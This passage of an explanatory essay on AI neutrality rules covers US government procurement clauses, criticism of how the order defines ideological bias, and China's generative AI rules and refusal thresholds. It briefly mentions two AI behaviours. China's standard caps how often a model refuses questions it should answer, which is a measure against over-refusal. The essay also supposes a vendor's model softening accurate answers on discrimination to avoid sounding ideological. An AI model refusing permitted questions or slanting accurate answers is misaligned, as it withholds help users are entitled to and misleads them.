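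This clause covers unintended slant, so it goes further than the order's rule for developers. Read literally, it also conflicts with truth-seeking. For example, the belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and an accurate answer puts it at a disadvantage. Contractors will presumably read "viewpoint" as "reasonable viewpoint", but the clause doesn't define which viewpoints are reasonable.

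The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, moved in the other direction after companies objected. A coalition of contractors said that firms reselling or running other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which builds software platforms that use such models, asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

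The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that people will disagree about what counts as ideological. An official could use the phrase to exclude a vendor for content the administration dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks some of this risk remains, but that the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse.

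The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo containing model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Military buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the principles is mandatory.

### Whether the order is neutral

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, but Vought's restatement of the principle omits the example. The order's description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios observes that the order therefore defines bias partly by the government's own position on disputed questions.

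The swap test supports this criticism. If an order demanded neutrality and named only Christian nationalism as an example of dogma, conservatives would reasonably doubt that officials would apply it evenly. The actual order's example could also make models less accurate. If a user asks whether employers discriminate by race, and the best studies find that they do, a vendor that fears losing a contract might soften the answer to avoid sounding ideological.

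The order's defenders can point to its main example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. People of any politics could object to that factual error. The order's rule against hidden partisan judgments also applies to conservative ones. The order covers only what the government buys, on the ground that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

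This defence supports the rule better than it supports the use of DEI as an example, since an agency could apply the rule without mentioning DEI, as the Energy Department's clause does. The order covers only government purchases, but it may also affect other customers, because a company may prefer to train one model for everyone. Axios notes that tech companies were already changing their policies in response to Republican complaints before Trump signed the order.

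### Official values in China

China's rules combine some impartial aims with an official ideology and don't aim at neutrality between ideologies. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. They also forbid discrimination by ethnicity, belief and sex, and require providers to improve accuracy.

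In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard that sets numerical thresholds for these requirements. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making a model avoid politics altogether.

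A model could not satisfy China's rules and also do well on a Chinese version of Anthropic's test. If one user asked for the case for one-party rule and another asked for the case against it, helping both equally would mean producing prohibited content. The American order restricts what the government will buy, but it permits open partisanship and allows a model to argue either side when a user asks. The Chinese rules forbid some positions however openly a model presents them.

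Both systems apply when a vendor offers a model to both governments. For sensitive uses, M-26-04 lets American agencies ask which changes a developer made to comply with another government's regulations. If asked, a developer would have to disclose that it had adapted its model to China's standard or to European law.
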